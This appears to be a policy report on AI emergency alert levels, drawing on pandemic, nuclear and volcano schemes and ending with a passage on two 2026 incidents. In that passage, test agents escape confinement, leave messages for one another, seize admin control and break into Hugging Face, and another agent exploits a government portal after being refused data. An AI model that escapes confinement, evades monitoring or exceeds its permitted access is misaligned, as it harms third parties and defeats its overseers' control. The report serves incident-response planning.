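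The UK also had a five-step COVID-19 alert level, which described the state of the epidemic. The government had published descriptions of how restrictions would change with the level, and level 4 meant keeping them in place. It nevertheless relaxed England's lockdown on 13 May 2020, and again on 1 June, while the level was still 4. After that, few people outside government had a practical use for the number, since the rules, and later the tiers, determined what they could do.

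### Did the levels help?

New Zealand's first lockdown coincided with a steep fall in infections, and by 8 June 2020 the country had no known active cases. Closed borders, testing and contact tracing all helped, as did the country's small population and isolation. The result shows that the combined response could work, but not how much the four alert levels contributed.

Nicholas Davies and colleagues, in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* (2021), estimated that England's tier 2 restrictions reduced transmission by about 2% and tier 3 by about 10%. Daniel Laydon and colleagues (2021) estimated larger reductions, of about 6% and 23%. Both studies suggest that tier 2 did very little, but their estimates for tier 3 can lead to different outcomes. If each infected person would otherwise infect 1.3 others, the first estimate implies that tier 3 lowers this number to 1.17 and the epidemic keeps growing,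 while the second implies that it falls to 1.0 and the epidemic stops growing.

These are estimates of the restrictions' effects. To isolate the effect of announcing a numbered level, researchers would need to compare places that had the same restrictions but didn't all announce a level. COVID-19 produced few such comparisons, because governments that changed the level nearly always changed the rules too. Areas in higher tiers also had more infection to begin with, and people frightened by it may stay at home without being told to.

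There is limited evidence that announcing an alert level can itself change behaviour. When ministers announced tier 4 on the evening of 19 December, crowds went to London's railway stations to leave before midnight, which could have carried the new variant to other regions. A government planning to suspend an AI model should likewise expect some users to rush to finish their work or copy what they can before the deadline.

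Surveys suggest that simple instructions are easier to follow. Researchers at University College London found in July 2020 that 45% of adults in England felt they broadly understood the rules, compared with about 90% across the UK during the strict spring lockdown. The July survey predates the three tiers, so it can't show whether they made the rules easier or harder to understand. But it suggests that a government gains little from a clear number if the rules behind it are confusing or keep changing.

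### International emergencies and the missing middle level

The International Health Regulations are the binding rules under which countries report dangerous outbreaks to WHO. They came into force in 2007 and now cover 196 countries, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). A country must always notify WHO of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. Gomez and colleagues borrow this rule for the AI incidents that their framework escalates immediately.

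For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause would usually meet the first two tests, so a government would have to report it before identifying the virus. The questions replaced an older list of diseases, and Fineberg's committee found them more flexible and useful.

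WHO's director-general decides, after hearing from an expert committee, whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern. Until 2025 the director-general could only answer yes or no. If the answer is yes, WHO issues temporary recommendations, which governments can ignore. During the swine flu pandemic, WHO repeatedly advised against restricting trade, yet several countries banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, although pork didn't spread the virus. WHO's review committee considered the lack of enforceable penalties the most important structural weakness of the rules.

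Those bans also punished countries for reporting an outbreak. An AI developer that reports a near miss could lose customers to a competitor that kept quiet. Officials can reduce that risk by keeping early reports confidential and checking other developers' models for the same fault.

The yes-or-no decision caused trouble at the start of COVID-19. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency because there were few cases outside China. Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one until 30 January, by which time confirmed cases had risen from under 600 to more than 7,800. After its first meeting, the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

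Supporters of a middle level argue that experts could then issue a serious warning on incomplete evidence. Without one, a government may take "not yet an emergency" as permission to wait. This is a good argument, and it also favours a modest lower level for AI. But a middle level would also give a divided committee an easy compromise, which might delay a full declaration. And many governments did little even after the emergency declaration of 30 January, so another kind of warning might not have made them act.

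The actions a middle level triggers would therefore matter more than its name. It could, for example, commit countries to share test results daily and check their stocks of protective equipment, which would do little harm if the outbreak died out. In 2021 a review committee proposed a "World Alert and Response Notice" for dangerous events that fell short of an emergency, and in 2022 the United States proposed an intermediate public health alert.

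The amendments countries adopted in June 2024 left out the middle level and added one at the top. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes a "pandemic emergency" as WHO's new highest alert, which took effect on 19 September 2025. To qualify, an international emergency must involve a communicable disease that is spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid, stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

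Unlike the old phase 6, the new category depends on consequences as well as spread. The words "high risk" should let WHO declare it before hospitals are full. But the new category doesn't help a committee that can't agree there is an emergency, as happened on 23 January 2020.

It also doesn't apply everywhere. The United States started the process of amending the rules (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*). It then formally rejected the result, along with a few other countries that mostly cited national sovereignty. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, calls the rejection misguided. An international AI alert level could have the same gap, which would be serious if the country that opted out were home to most of the frontier developers.

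## Do fixed levels fit events nobody has seen before?

American nuclear power plants are the best evidence that fixed levels can trigger the right actions quickly. Their operators have minutes to declare an emergency, based on written conditions. But engineers wrote those conditions after decades of studying how reactors fail. Volcanologists have a harder job because each volcano behaves differently, and their alert levels have a much weaker record. AI is closer to volcanoes than to reactors in this respect.

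### Four classes and a 15-minute clock

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, sorts emergencies into four classes. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* gives the definition and purpose of each class.

| Class | What has happened | What the declaration sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety at the plant may be declining, or there is a security threat | Staff get ready and start handling information systematically |
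| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities get current information |
| Site Area Emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and the people needed for an evacuation take up their posts |
| General Emergency | The reactor core is badly damaged or soon will be, or attackers have taken physical control from the staff | Predetermined measures to protect the public begin |

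Each plant keeps a list of observable conditions that put it in one of these classes. The industry calls these triggers "emergency action levels". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* gives the example of a plant losing electricity. If the outside grid fails to supply essential circuits for more than 15 minutes, the plant declares an Unusual Event. If only one backup source remains, it declares an Alert, and if that source fails too, it declares a Site Area Emergency. A prolonged loss of all power is a General Emergency.

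Suppose the last backup fails at 2 a.m. The shift manager should declare a Site Area Emergency by about 2.15, or sooner if power clearly won't return in time. No minister or company director has to agree first. According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, the plant has 15 minutes after the declaration to notify state and county authorities, so they should know by 2.30. It must tell the NRC as soon as possible and within an hour of the declaration.

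Declaring a General Emergency also requires the plant to recommend that people nearby take shelter or leave. Local governments still decide what to tell the public, and elected officials control the evacuation.

### Why the nuclear scheme works, and where it slips

The scheme relies on a detailed picture of how a reactor can harm people. To escape, radioactive material has to pass three barriers: the metal cladding around the fuel, the cooling system, and the containment building. Under a draft revision of the Nuclear Energy Institute's industry guide, *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, losing the first two barriers while the third is under threat leads to a General Emergency, even if a radiation estimate alone would justify only a lower class. Engineers know what usually follows such failures, so they don't have to wait for a release before declaring the emergency.

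They also know which instruments to trust. The guide tells plants to check gauges regularly and to set triggers within the range each gauge can measure. It advises against a trigger such as "off-scale high", because a broken gauge might give the same reading. For most measurements of an AI system's behaviour, nobody knows nearly this much about when they are wrong.

Even with these advantages, plants sometimes declare emergencies late. The NRC (2011) found 13 real events between 2000 and 2009 in which a plant declared an emergency too late or never did. Staff did well in drills. The 15-minute goal had existed since 1995, but only as guidance. The late declarations involved the two lowest classes, and none of the events required action to protect the public. It is hard to say how common the problem was without the total number of declarations, but the NRC responded by making the 15-minute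 capability a legal requirement.

Plants designed their drills to let evaluators watch every part of the response, so the simulated emergency nearly always moved up one class at a time. The radioactive release came after the General Emergency was declared and stopped before the exercise ended. The NRC concluded that staff were learning to expect accidents unlike the ones they would probably face, and it required more varied exercises.

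The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 exposed a larger gap. A plant could classify an emergency correctly and still take the wrong actions. In an ordinary accident, it might evacuate the site, gather workers to count them, and staff its emergency centres. During an armed attack or an aircraft strike, these steps could endanger the people needed to save the reactor.

The NRC ordered changes soon after the attacks and published example triggers in 2005. Under one, a plant declares an Alert when it receives a validated warning of a threat from a large aircraft less than 30 minutes away, even if nothing has gone wrong at the plant. All the plants had adopted the new triggers before the NRC wrote them into its regulations in 2011. Regulators can thus add an unfamiliar threat to a fixed scheme, but they took about ten years to make these changes permanent.

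The scheme also fits new kinds of reactor poorly. The industry's draft guide doesn't apply to small modular reactors, whose accidents develop more slowly and release less radiation. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting every type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, which gives plants more freedom in how they meet the required standard. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said he did not want to force new technologies into unsuitable licensing rules, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. He was talking about licensing in general, not about the four emergency classes. But if a change of reactor design can require new triggers, a scheme for AI models will need revising far more often.

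### The event scale that was never meant to steer a response

Another nuclear scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, is probably better known to the public. It dates from 1990 and runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses it to explain how serious an event is, and tells governments not to base emergency measures on it.

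In the Fukushima accident, the official rating lagged behind the need to evacuate. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, three reactors at the Japanese plant suffered core damage. On 12 March the Japanese regulator gave the accident a provisional rating of 4, and by that evening the government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. The regulator raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. If the government had waited for a rating of 5 before evacuating that area, residents would have stayed there almost a week longer.

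Fukushima's rating rose for the last time because officials had now estimated how much radioactive material had escaped, most of it in March. The new rating matched Chernobyl's, and many people abroad thought the plant was getting worse. Officials can rate severity more accurately as evidence comes in, but an alert level is most useful before the evidence is complete. A government could use both for an AI incident, but it would have to give them very different names.

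### What volcano alert levels show

The US Geological Survey (USGS) has used the same four alert levels (normal, advisory, watch and warning) for all its volcanoes since 2006. But some volcanoes shake for months and then go quiet, while others erupt with hardly any notice. The same number of earthquakes can mean different things at two volcanoes, so scientists have to decide what is unusual for each one.

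The geographer Carina Fearnley interviewed staff at five USGS observatories between 2007 and 2009 to find out how they chose volcano alert levels. In *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level* (2013), she reports that scientists often struggled to interpret what a volcano was doing. They also weighed the social and environmental risks of changing the level, so their choice depended partly on how they thought people would react.

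They had reason to think about this. In 1982 a USGS notice about a possible hazard near Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort in California, angered residents, who blamed it for damage to tourism and property prices. No eruption followed. Fearnley's interviews suggest that written definitions don't remove discretion when the evidence is ambiguous, and may only make that discretion harder to see. The interviews can't show whether a stricter rule would have produced better levels.

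In *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (2014), Winson and colleagues looked at eruptions around the world between 1990 and 2013 and found that the alert level had accurately reflected the danger beforehand in only 19% of cases. For larger eruptions, the figure was about 30%, probably because these tend to give longer and stronger signals. This is a poor record, but some misses matter less than others, because some volcanoes erupt so often that nobody would benefit from a change of level before each small explosion.

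An alert scale tied to specific actions can still fail if officials don't raise the level in time, as happened at Mount Ontake in Japan. The volcano erupted on 27 September 2014 and left 63 people dead or missing. Japan ties its five volcano alert levels to instructions, and level 2 would have kept climbers away from the crater. Instruments had picked up extra earthquakes earlier that month, but officials judged the signs too weak and left the mountain at level 1, which was then labelled "normal".

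New Zealand's scientists raised the volcanic alert level at Whakaari, also called White Island, from 1 to 2 three weeks before the eruption of 9 December 2019. Level 2 was the highest the scale offered without an eruption. But the level only described the volcano and did not close it to visitors. Tour companies kept taking people to the crater, and 22 of the 47 people on the island died.

AI developers have some advantages over volcanologists. They can test a model before release, run copies of it to reproduce a fault, and often switch it off. But the next model may behave differently from the last, so past incidents are a less reliable guide than a volcano's earlier eruptions.

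### One number can hide the kind of event

An armed attack on a nuclear plant and a leaking pipe can both be Site Area Emergencies, but the responses differ. AI incidents could differ at least as much. In the two invented cases below, officials assign level 3 on the illustrative scale because each incident could cause severe harm but hasn't yet.

In the first case, a thief copies the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. In the second, a model that manages accounts for several hospitals begins giving itself access that nobody approved. It runs on its developer's servers, and the developer can still stop it.

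| Action | Stolen weights | Misbehaving hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Convene officials and the developer's engineers | Yes | Yes |
| Preserve logs and other evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Warn operators of critical services | Yes, about likely attacks | Yes, about access the model may have changed |
| Suspend the developer's service | Little effect on the thief | Usually among the first steps |
| Ask cloud companies to look for copies | Urgent | Only if the model may have copied itself |
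| Undo what the model has changed | Nothing to undo yet | Urgent |
| Bring in police and intelligence agencies | Immediately | If someone may have tampered with it |

The default action at level 3 is to ask the developer to suspend or restrict the model. That suits the hospital case if the hospitals can manage their accounts by hand. It does almost nothing about the theft, and it could take a tool away from people trying to find and fix the weaknesses the thief might exploit.

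This criticism is sound but applies mainly to the later actions. The first three rows of the table are much the same in both cases, and officials can start on them before they understand the event. Naming the cause in the alert would remove much of the remaining confusion. The USGS does something similar by giving pilots a separate colour code. When lava approaches a town, the ground alert can be at its highest level while the aviation code stays lower because there is little ash in the air.

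### The event may match no trigger

If an event at a nuclear plant fits none of the listed conditions, the shift manager can compare its actual or likely consequences with the definitions of the four emergency classes and declare the one that fits. The Nuclear Energy Institute considers this judgement necessary even after all the effort put into the list.

An AI scheme could do the same by basing its levels on what might happen to people and who can still intervene. A government can recognise that a developer has lost control of a system connected to hospitals even if it never imagined that particular failure.

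Ortega proposes another way to catch unforeseen events. A developer would report any event that weakens a claim in its national security case, and one of those claims could be that the listed risks are comprehensive. The developer would then have to report any serious danger its model caused that was missing from the list. For example, if the developer had considered phishing and stolen passwords but its model found some other way into a power company's network, the developer would have to report it even if nobody had written a trigger for that method.

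Deciding which surprises count is difficult. AI models do unexpected things every day, most of them harmless, and Ortega does not specify how strong the evidence must be before an event weakens a claim. A surprise should therefore automatically trigger only a small response, such as a report and a call between the developer and a duty officer. Officials can reserve suspension of a model for cases where they can explain the danger.

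Not knowing what is happening can also trigger an alert. An American nuclear plant that loses its main control-room readings for more than 15 minutes has to declare an emergency, even if the reactor is fine. The AI equivalent would be a developer that can't tell what its system is doing or where it is running. A trigger like this covers many failures that no one has foreseen, but it depends on the developer admitting that it doesn't know.

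Judgement also has drawbacks. The scientists at Ontake had discretion to raise the alert level and decided against it. A general clause helps only if the person using it is willing to act on weak evidence.

### An emergency may move faster than the officials

In a hypothetical AI-driven attack, the number of affected computers doubles every hour. A government that must climb from level 1 to level 4 one step at a time, with a two-hour meeting before each step, takes six hours, and the number grows 64-fold in that time. If the rules let officials go straight to level 4 after one two-hour meeting, the number grows fourfold. If a duty officer can declare level 4 within 15 minutes, it grows by only about 19%.

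Most of the delay in this example comes from the rules about meetings and steps. Officials should be free to skip levels, as nuclear plant operators are. When several triggers apply, operators declare the highest class the triggers justify, without first declaring the lower ones. Officials should also rehearse skipping levels, since people who have only practised moving up one level at a time may hesitate to skip any.

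Faster declarations may cause an overburdened team to miss something more urgent. After a fire broke out at an American plant in April 1991, the crew was so busy fighting it and dealing with its effects that they failed to notify some key emergency staff. The NRC later required plants to show that people with emergency duties wouldn't have other jobs at the same time. An AI developer should likewise assign someone other than the engineers containing the incident to call the government.

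No duty officer can respond in time to a system that does its damage in seconds. Chatham House wants developers to build in two kinds of automatic protection. A circuit breaker interrupts particular dangerous outputs, such as an answer that solves the main obstacle to building a biological weapon, while a "kill switch" pauses or shuts down the whole system. If these fail, the government will respond too late to prevent the initial harm under any of these alert schemes. If they work, the alert level doesn't have to stop that harm and can instead govern what follows, including who gets a warning and when the system may restart.

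### A permanent danger can leave the level stuck

The American colour-coded terrorism scale never fell below yellow, and an AI alert level could get stuck too if it responded to dangers that never go away. Nuclear plants avoid this by defining normal conditions separately for each stage of operation, so an open reactor vessel is expected during refuelling but would be alarming at full power. Planned maintenance that briefly meets a trigger doesn't count as an emergency, as long as the work goes to plan and stays within the plant's licence.

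An AI scheme could set a baseline in a similar way. The baseline would include the usual rate of diffuse harms and the existence of models that can write attack code, so neither would raise the level by itself.

An alert level that stays the same for years does less damage if it can still be raised. Kilauea, in Hawaii, erupted almost continuously from 1983 to 2018, and for years its alert level was "watch". When lava broke out in a residential area in May 2018, the USGS could still raise the level to "warning". Residents had written updates for everyday changes, which were more useful than an unchanging alert level.

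A baseline may creep upwards. If AI-enabled fraud grows by 5% a month, it will be 80% higher after a year, although no single month looks alarming. Officials would need to compare current harm with the level on a fixed date as well as with last month's, and say publicly when they had changed the baseline. Otherwise the alert level could stay at 1 while harm kept rising.

### Developers may manage to the threshold

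A company that wants to avoid the consequences of a trigger has a reason to stay just below it. In Ortega's scheme, it could do this by making few claims about safety. He suggests that a government agency could review each safety case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. It would then be hard for the company to treat a novel attack as outside its claims, even if it had never mentioned the method.

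Nuclear plants face a milder version of the problem. Suppose a cooling pump fails to start automatically and the plant meets the condition for an Alert. If an operator starts the pump by hand before the shift manager can declare the Alert, the plant doesn't have to declare it for that fault. This is sensible, because the danger has gone, but it could tempt a manager to delay declaring an Alert in the hope that the fault will be fixed first. The industry's guide says the 15 minutes are not a "grace period" for fixing a problem to avoid a declaration.

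The guide has a better safeguard for emergencies that staff discover only after they have ended. The plant doesn't declare an emergency, but it must report the missed event to the NRC within an hour of discovering it. AI developers could have the same duty. A company that contained an incident quickly would avoid the alert, and perhaps a suspension, but would still have to report the incident.

None of this will catch a company that hides its records. To catch one, the government would need inspectors, protected whistleblowers and penalties. Vague levels wouldn't catch it either, and they would make it easier for the company to argue that a rule doesn't apply. Clear triggers at least give inspectors something to check.

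### Improvisation has its own record

In a real emergency, officials improvise under pressure, often with bad information. Critics of fixed levels sometimes compare them instead with an ideal response in which officials choose exactly the right measures. In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, Ortega notes, Pennsylvania's governor advised a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the reactor began to melt down. The advice covered pregnant women and young children within five miles, but well over 100,000 people left. At Chernobyl in 1986, the authorities took about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town.

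The lack of alert levels is only part of the explanation. Pennsylvania's officials also received confused reports from the plant, and Soviet officials had a habit of secrecy. But both cases show how long a decision can take when people have to work out what is happening, what they have the authority to do and what they should do, all at once. The four American emergency classes grew out of reforms after Three Mile Island.

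At Fukushima, the government acted faster, but its evacuation plans covered only about 10 kilometres and it had to extend the area to 20. Staff moved frail hospital patients long distances without proper medical care, and around 50 of them died during the evacuation or soon afterwards. More evacuation levels could have saved them only if someone had also arranged ambulances, doctors and hospitals to receive them.

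Improvisation can also work. On 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration shut down American airspace within about an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. The order was unprecedented, but it was simple, officials had the authority to give it, and air traffic controllers were trained to carry it out because they direct planes to land every day. Officials might be able to improvise in a new kind of AI emergency if developers had already practised shutting down each of their services.

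To avoid improvisation, Chatham House proposes settling a plan's purpose and main obligations in advance and keeping the components modular, so that officials can choose those that fit. It cites the case of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft on phasing them down existed years before countries agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The example shows that a ready text can speed up a deal once politicians want one, but it is only weak evidence about emergencies, where the delay is measured in hours.

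A scheme with fixed actions can still let officials depart from an action they can see is wrong. The NRC requires plants to be able to classify an emergency within 15 minutes, but it may excuse a delay if staff were doing something more urgent to protect the public and the delay did not deprive state and local authorities of the chance to act. Presumed coupling would give an AI scheme a similar exception.

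### Five ways to design the scale

The designs below share a basic idea but handle unfamiliar events differently. The ratings are judgements based on evidence from other hazards, since no government has tried these designs on AI emergencies.

| Design | Speed | Fit to unfamiliar events | Accountability | Public clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ladder: each level has compulsory actions | High when officials can observe the trigger | Low | High, because anyone can check whether the actions followed | High |
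| Ladder with override: the same actions, unless an official objects | High | Medium, because officials can drop a bad action but may have no substitute | High if the official must give written reasons | Fairly high |
| Separate threat and response scales | Medium, because somebody has to make two decisions | High | Medium, because each body can blame the other | Low to medium |
| Level plus menu of actions | High for the first meeting, lower for the choice that follows | High if the menu is broad | Medium, or higher if officials record their choice | Medium |
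| Time-limited alerts: each describes one danger and expires | Medium, because someone has to write each alert | High | High, because officials must justify an extension | High during an alert |

The designs differ more in the stolen-weights case. Under a fixed ladder, the government asks the developer to suspend its service, which does little to stop the thief. With an override, an official can cancel that request but still has to work out what to do instead. With separate scales, the threat level can rise to severe and hospitals and power companies can move to a higher response level while the developer's service keeps running.

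A menu would work best here if it already included a search for copies and private warnings to likely targets. Officials could use a time-limited alert to explain the theft clearly, but the stolen copy would still exist when the alert expired. They would then have to decide whether the remaining danger justified extending the alert or should be treated as part of the baseline.

The fixed ladder does better with the misbehaving hospital model. It is quick and probably right, as long as someone has checked that suspending the model won't interrupt care. Officials choosing from a menu might spend an hour debating whether a partial restriction would be enough while the model kept giving itself access.

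A government could use different designs at different levels. Level 2 of the illustrative scale could use a fixed ladder, because its actions, a meeting and a request for information, suit almost any incident. At level 3, officials could choose from a menu of actions, one of which would take effect by default if they hadn't decided within two hours. The default might be to block the dangerous function if the model is hosted, or to warn the likely targets if its weights were stolen. A level 4 suspension order could have a time limit.

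This combination would be harder to explain than four simple steps, but the public doesn't need to know most of it. Householders need to know what the danger is and what to do, while developers need the full menu of measures, the deadlines and the name of the person who can authorise each measure. Officials and developers would have to rehearse the choices together, including cases that skip a level or match nothing on the list.

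## How would alert levels have handled the incidents of 2026?

In the two best-documented AI incidents of 2026, an alert scale would have made little difference unless the law had also required the developer to report early. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files behind an Australian government health website, and the government didn't hear about it for 84 days. In July, other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack was over before the public knew AI was involved.

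The comparison below is the author's own. It applies three schemes to both incidents: the illustrative four-level scale, the framework in which Gomez and colleagues sort incidents into escalate, alert or discard, and a scale whose level 3 offers a menu of actions. No government was using any of them. Hindsight also makes all three look better than they are, because anyone looking back knows which warning signs mattered but doesn't see how many similar signs came to nothing.

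### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had turned off some of the safeguards used in its public models and ran the models as agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help them pass the tests. They escaped the environment, used login credentials that others had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running without its usual protections. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

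OpenAI had seen warning signs. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store in May, and around the end of that month an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the faults it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

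| Date | What officials could have known | Level | Action | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Nothing, unless OpenAI had to report near misses | 2, if it had reported | Meet within 24 hours and question OpenAI | Possibly a longer halt to the tests, and no attack |
| 11–13 July | Nothing | 1 | Routine monitoring | None |
| 16 July | An AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face, but not whose it was | 2 | Meet by 17 July and question developers | OpenAI might have found the link two or three days sooner |
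| 20 July | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | 3 | Ask OpenAI to halt the models and tell critical services | A slightly faster shutdown |
| 18 August | OpenAI was pausing some training | 2 | Keep asking for related incidents | The Medicare case might have come to light |
| 26 August | How many agents took part, and which signs OpenAI had missed | 2, then 1 | Check the repairs before standing down | None on this attack |

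The best chance to prevent the attack came on 5 July, but this is also where hindsight makes it easiest to overestimate what an alert scheme would have done. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the agents' message board. If OpenAI had filed a report that week, it might have described a fault in bought-in software, as it did to the software's maker on 6 July, and a duty officer could easily have closed the file. To prevent that, OpenAI would have needed to state that its own agents had caused the damage, and whether they could reach the internet.

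Fixing the known faults was not enough either, because the agents found another weakness within days. Officials would have had to persuade OpenAI to keep the tests stopped until it had a better way to confine the agents, and to do so before any outside company had reported harm.

### When nobody knows whose agents they are

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". It described unauthorised access to internal data and credentials, but no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models. That is enough for level 2, but nobody knew which developer to question. The illustrative scale doesn't cover this case, and the obvious remedy is to send the same questions to every frontier developer.

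Between them, OpenAI and Hugging Face had the evidence needed to identify the agents. OpenAI had files containing stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found the credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, and Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

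If officials had brought the companies together on 17 July, the companies might have linked the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI's agents the next day. This would not have helped Hugging Face, where the intrusion had ended, but the agents were still causing trouble inside OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained much wider control of OpenAI's research systems, and some created connections that could have exposed internal equipment to the internet. OpenAI might have prevented this by stopping the tests on 18 July.

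The Gomez framework could have led to two different results on 16 July. Nobody had identified the developer, so nobody could confirm that it could shut the system down, and a strict assessor would have escalated at once. Officials who followed the more lenient approach of Gomez and colleagues' own test would have gone on to assess the harm, which probably rated a 3 (substantial) on what was known that day. An intruder who altered models that other organisations download could have done far more damage, so these officials would have issued a near-miss alert.

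The strict reading is safer in this case but would be hard to sustain, because any criminal who ran an AI agent anonymously would trigger an international escalation. An alert would probably have been enough, but neither an alert nor an escalation determines what to ask of the developer.

### Asking for the right suspension

By 20 July there was a good case for level 3. OpenAI's agents had left their confinement and broken into another company, and OpenAI had taken a week to realise it. But it was unclear what to ask OpenAI to suspend, because the model that did most of the damage had never been on sale.

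A hurried official might have asked OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from its customers. That would have repeated much of the disruption of the Fable 5 suspension while adding very little safety, since the customers' version had protections that the test version lacked. A menu of government actions would have worked better only if its writers had thought about internal testing and included stopping a type of test, cutting test systems off from the internet and halting a model's internal use. OpenAI took all three steps itself.

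Level 4 would have added little. OpenAI was cooperating, so officials did not need an order, and the public could not have done anything useful in response to a warning. Hugging Face could contact the affected people and organisations, and promised to do so.

### The Medicare portal

In June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching what Australia spends on medicines. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions, and read both public and non-public files. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

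The access happened on 18 June, American time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and texts, puts it early on 19 June in Australia, so the 84 days before OpenAI emailed the government are 83 by the Australian calendar. OpenAI detected the access on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). No alert scheme could have acted during the first 54 days, because even OpenAI didn't know about the access. OpenAI then took 30 days to email the government, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

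| Date | What officials could have known | Level | Action | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Nothing | 1 | Routine monitoring | None |
| 11 August | Nothing, unless OpenAI had to report | 2, if it had reported | Meet within 24 hours and ask which other sites the agents had entered | The portal's weakness closed about a month sooner |
| 10 September | An AI model had run instructions on a government server | 2, once someone read the email | Meet within 24 hours and call OpenAI | The portal offline about three days sooner |
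| 15 September | The weakness was real, and the known harm was low | 2 | Bring in AI specialists and check other government sites | Specialists involved four days sooner |
| 19 September | OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face in July | 2, or 3 if the agents could still get out | Ask OpenAI to restrict its agents if necessary | Little, because the access had ended |

A duty to report within 24 hours would have saved the most time, because the government would have heard by 12 August instead of 10 September. There is no sign that the agent came back in the meantime, so an earlier report would probably not have reduced the harm it did. But the portal stayed online for another month with a weakness that other people could have found.

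ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds that the company had wanted to finish its investigation before sending a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Under a reporting rule, companies should therefore send a first notice before they finish investigating. The rule should apply even if a company is already in contact with senior officials. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the government received formal notice.

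### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September to a public address for tips about security faults. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. They began testing the claim on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening. They also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

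Under a level 2 rule, officials would have met by Saturday afternoon. They could have taken a statistics website offline as a precaution and tested the claim afterwards. But this assumes the person who opened the email knew the scale and was willing to use it on an unconfirmed tip. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the inbox also attracted hoaxes. A dedicated telephone line for frontier developers would have helped more than the alert level.

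Services Australia reasonably rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later agreed that the direct consequences were minor. On a scale based only on harm, the incident would have stayed at level 1. But the agent's behaviour deserved attention, because a system that breaks into a harmless portal after being refused data might do the same at a hospital or a bank.

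The low rating may also have affected who heard about the case. On 19 September a minister's adviser asked by text whether anyone had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. Services Australia's security chief replied that nobody had, because his team was concentrating on verifying and repairing the fault. The case partly supported Grundy and Sadler's doubts about using Australia's cyber arrangements for AI incidents. The cyber team found and fixed the fault, but the AI specialists were left out for nine days.

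On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases that did not include the Medicare breach. Under the framework, incidents that affect an outside organisation go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". The documents also show that ministerial staff feared OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and that the security chief planned to seek an agreement that the company would publish nothing without mutual consent. Once the portal was offline, there was much less reason to keep its weakness secret. An alert scheme could set a date by which officials must tell the public.

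### Treating the two incidents as one pattern

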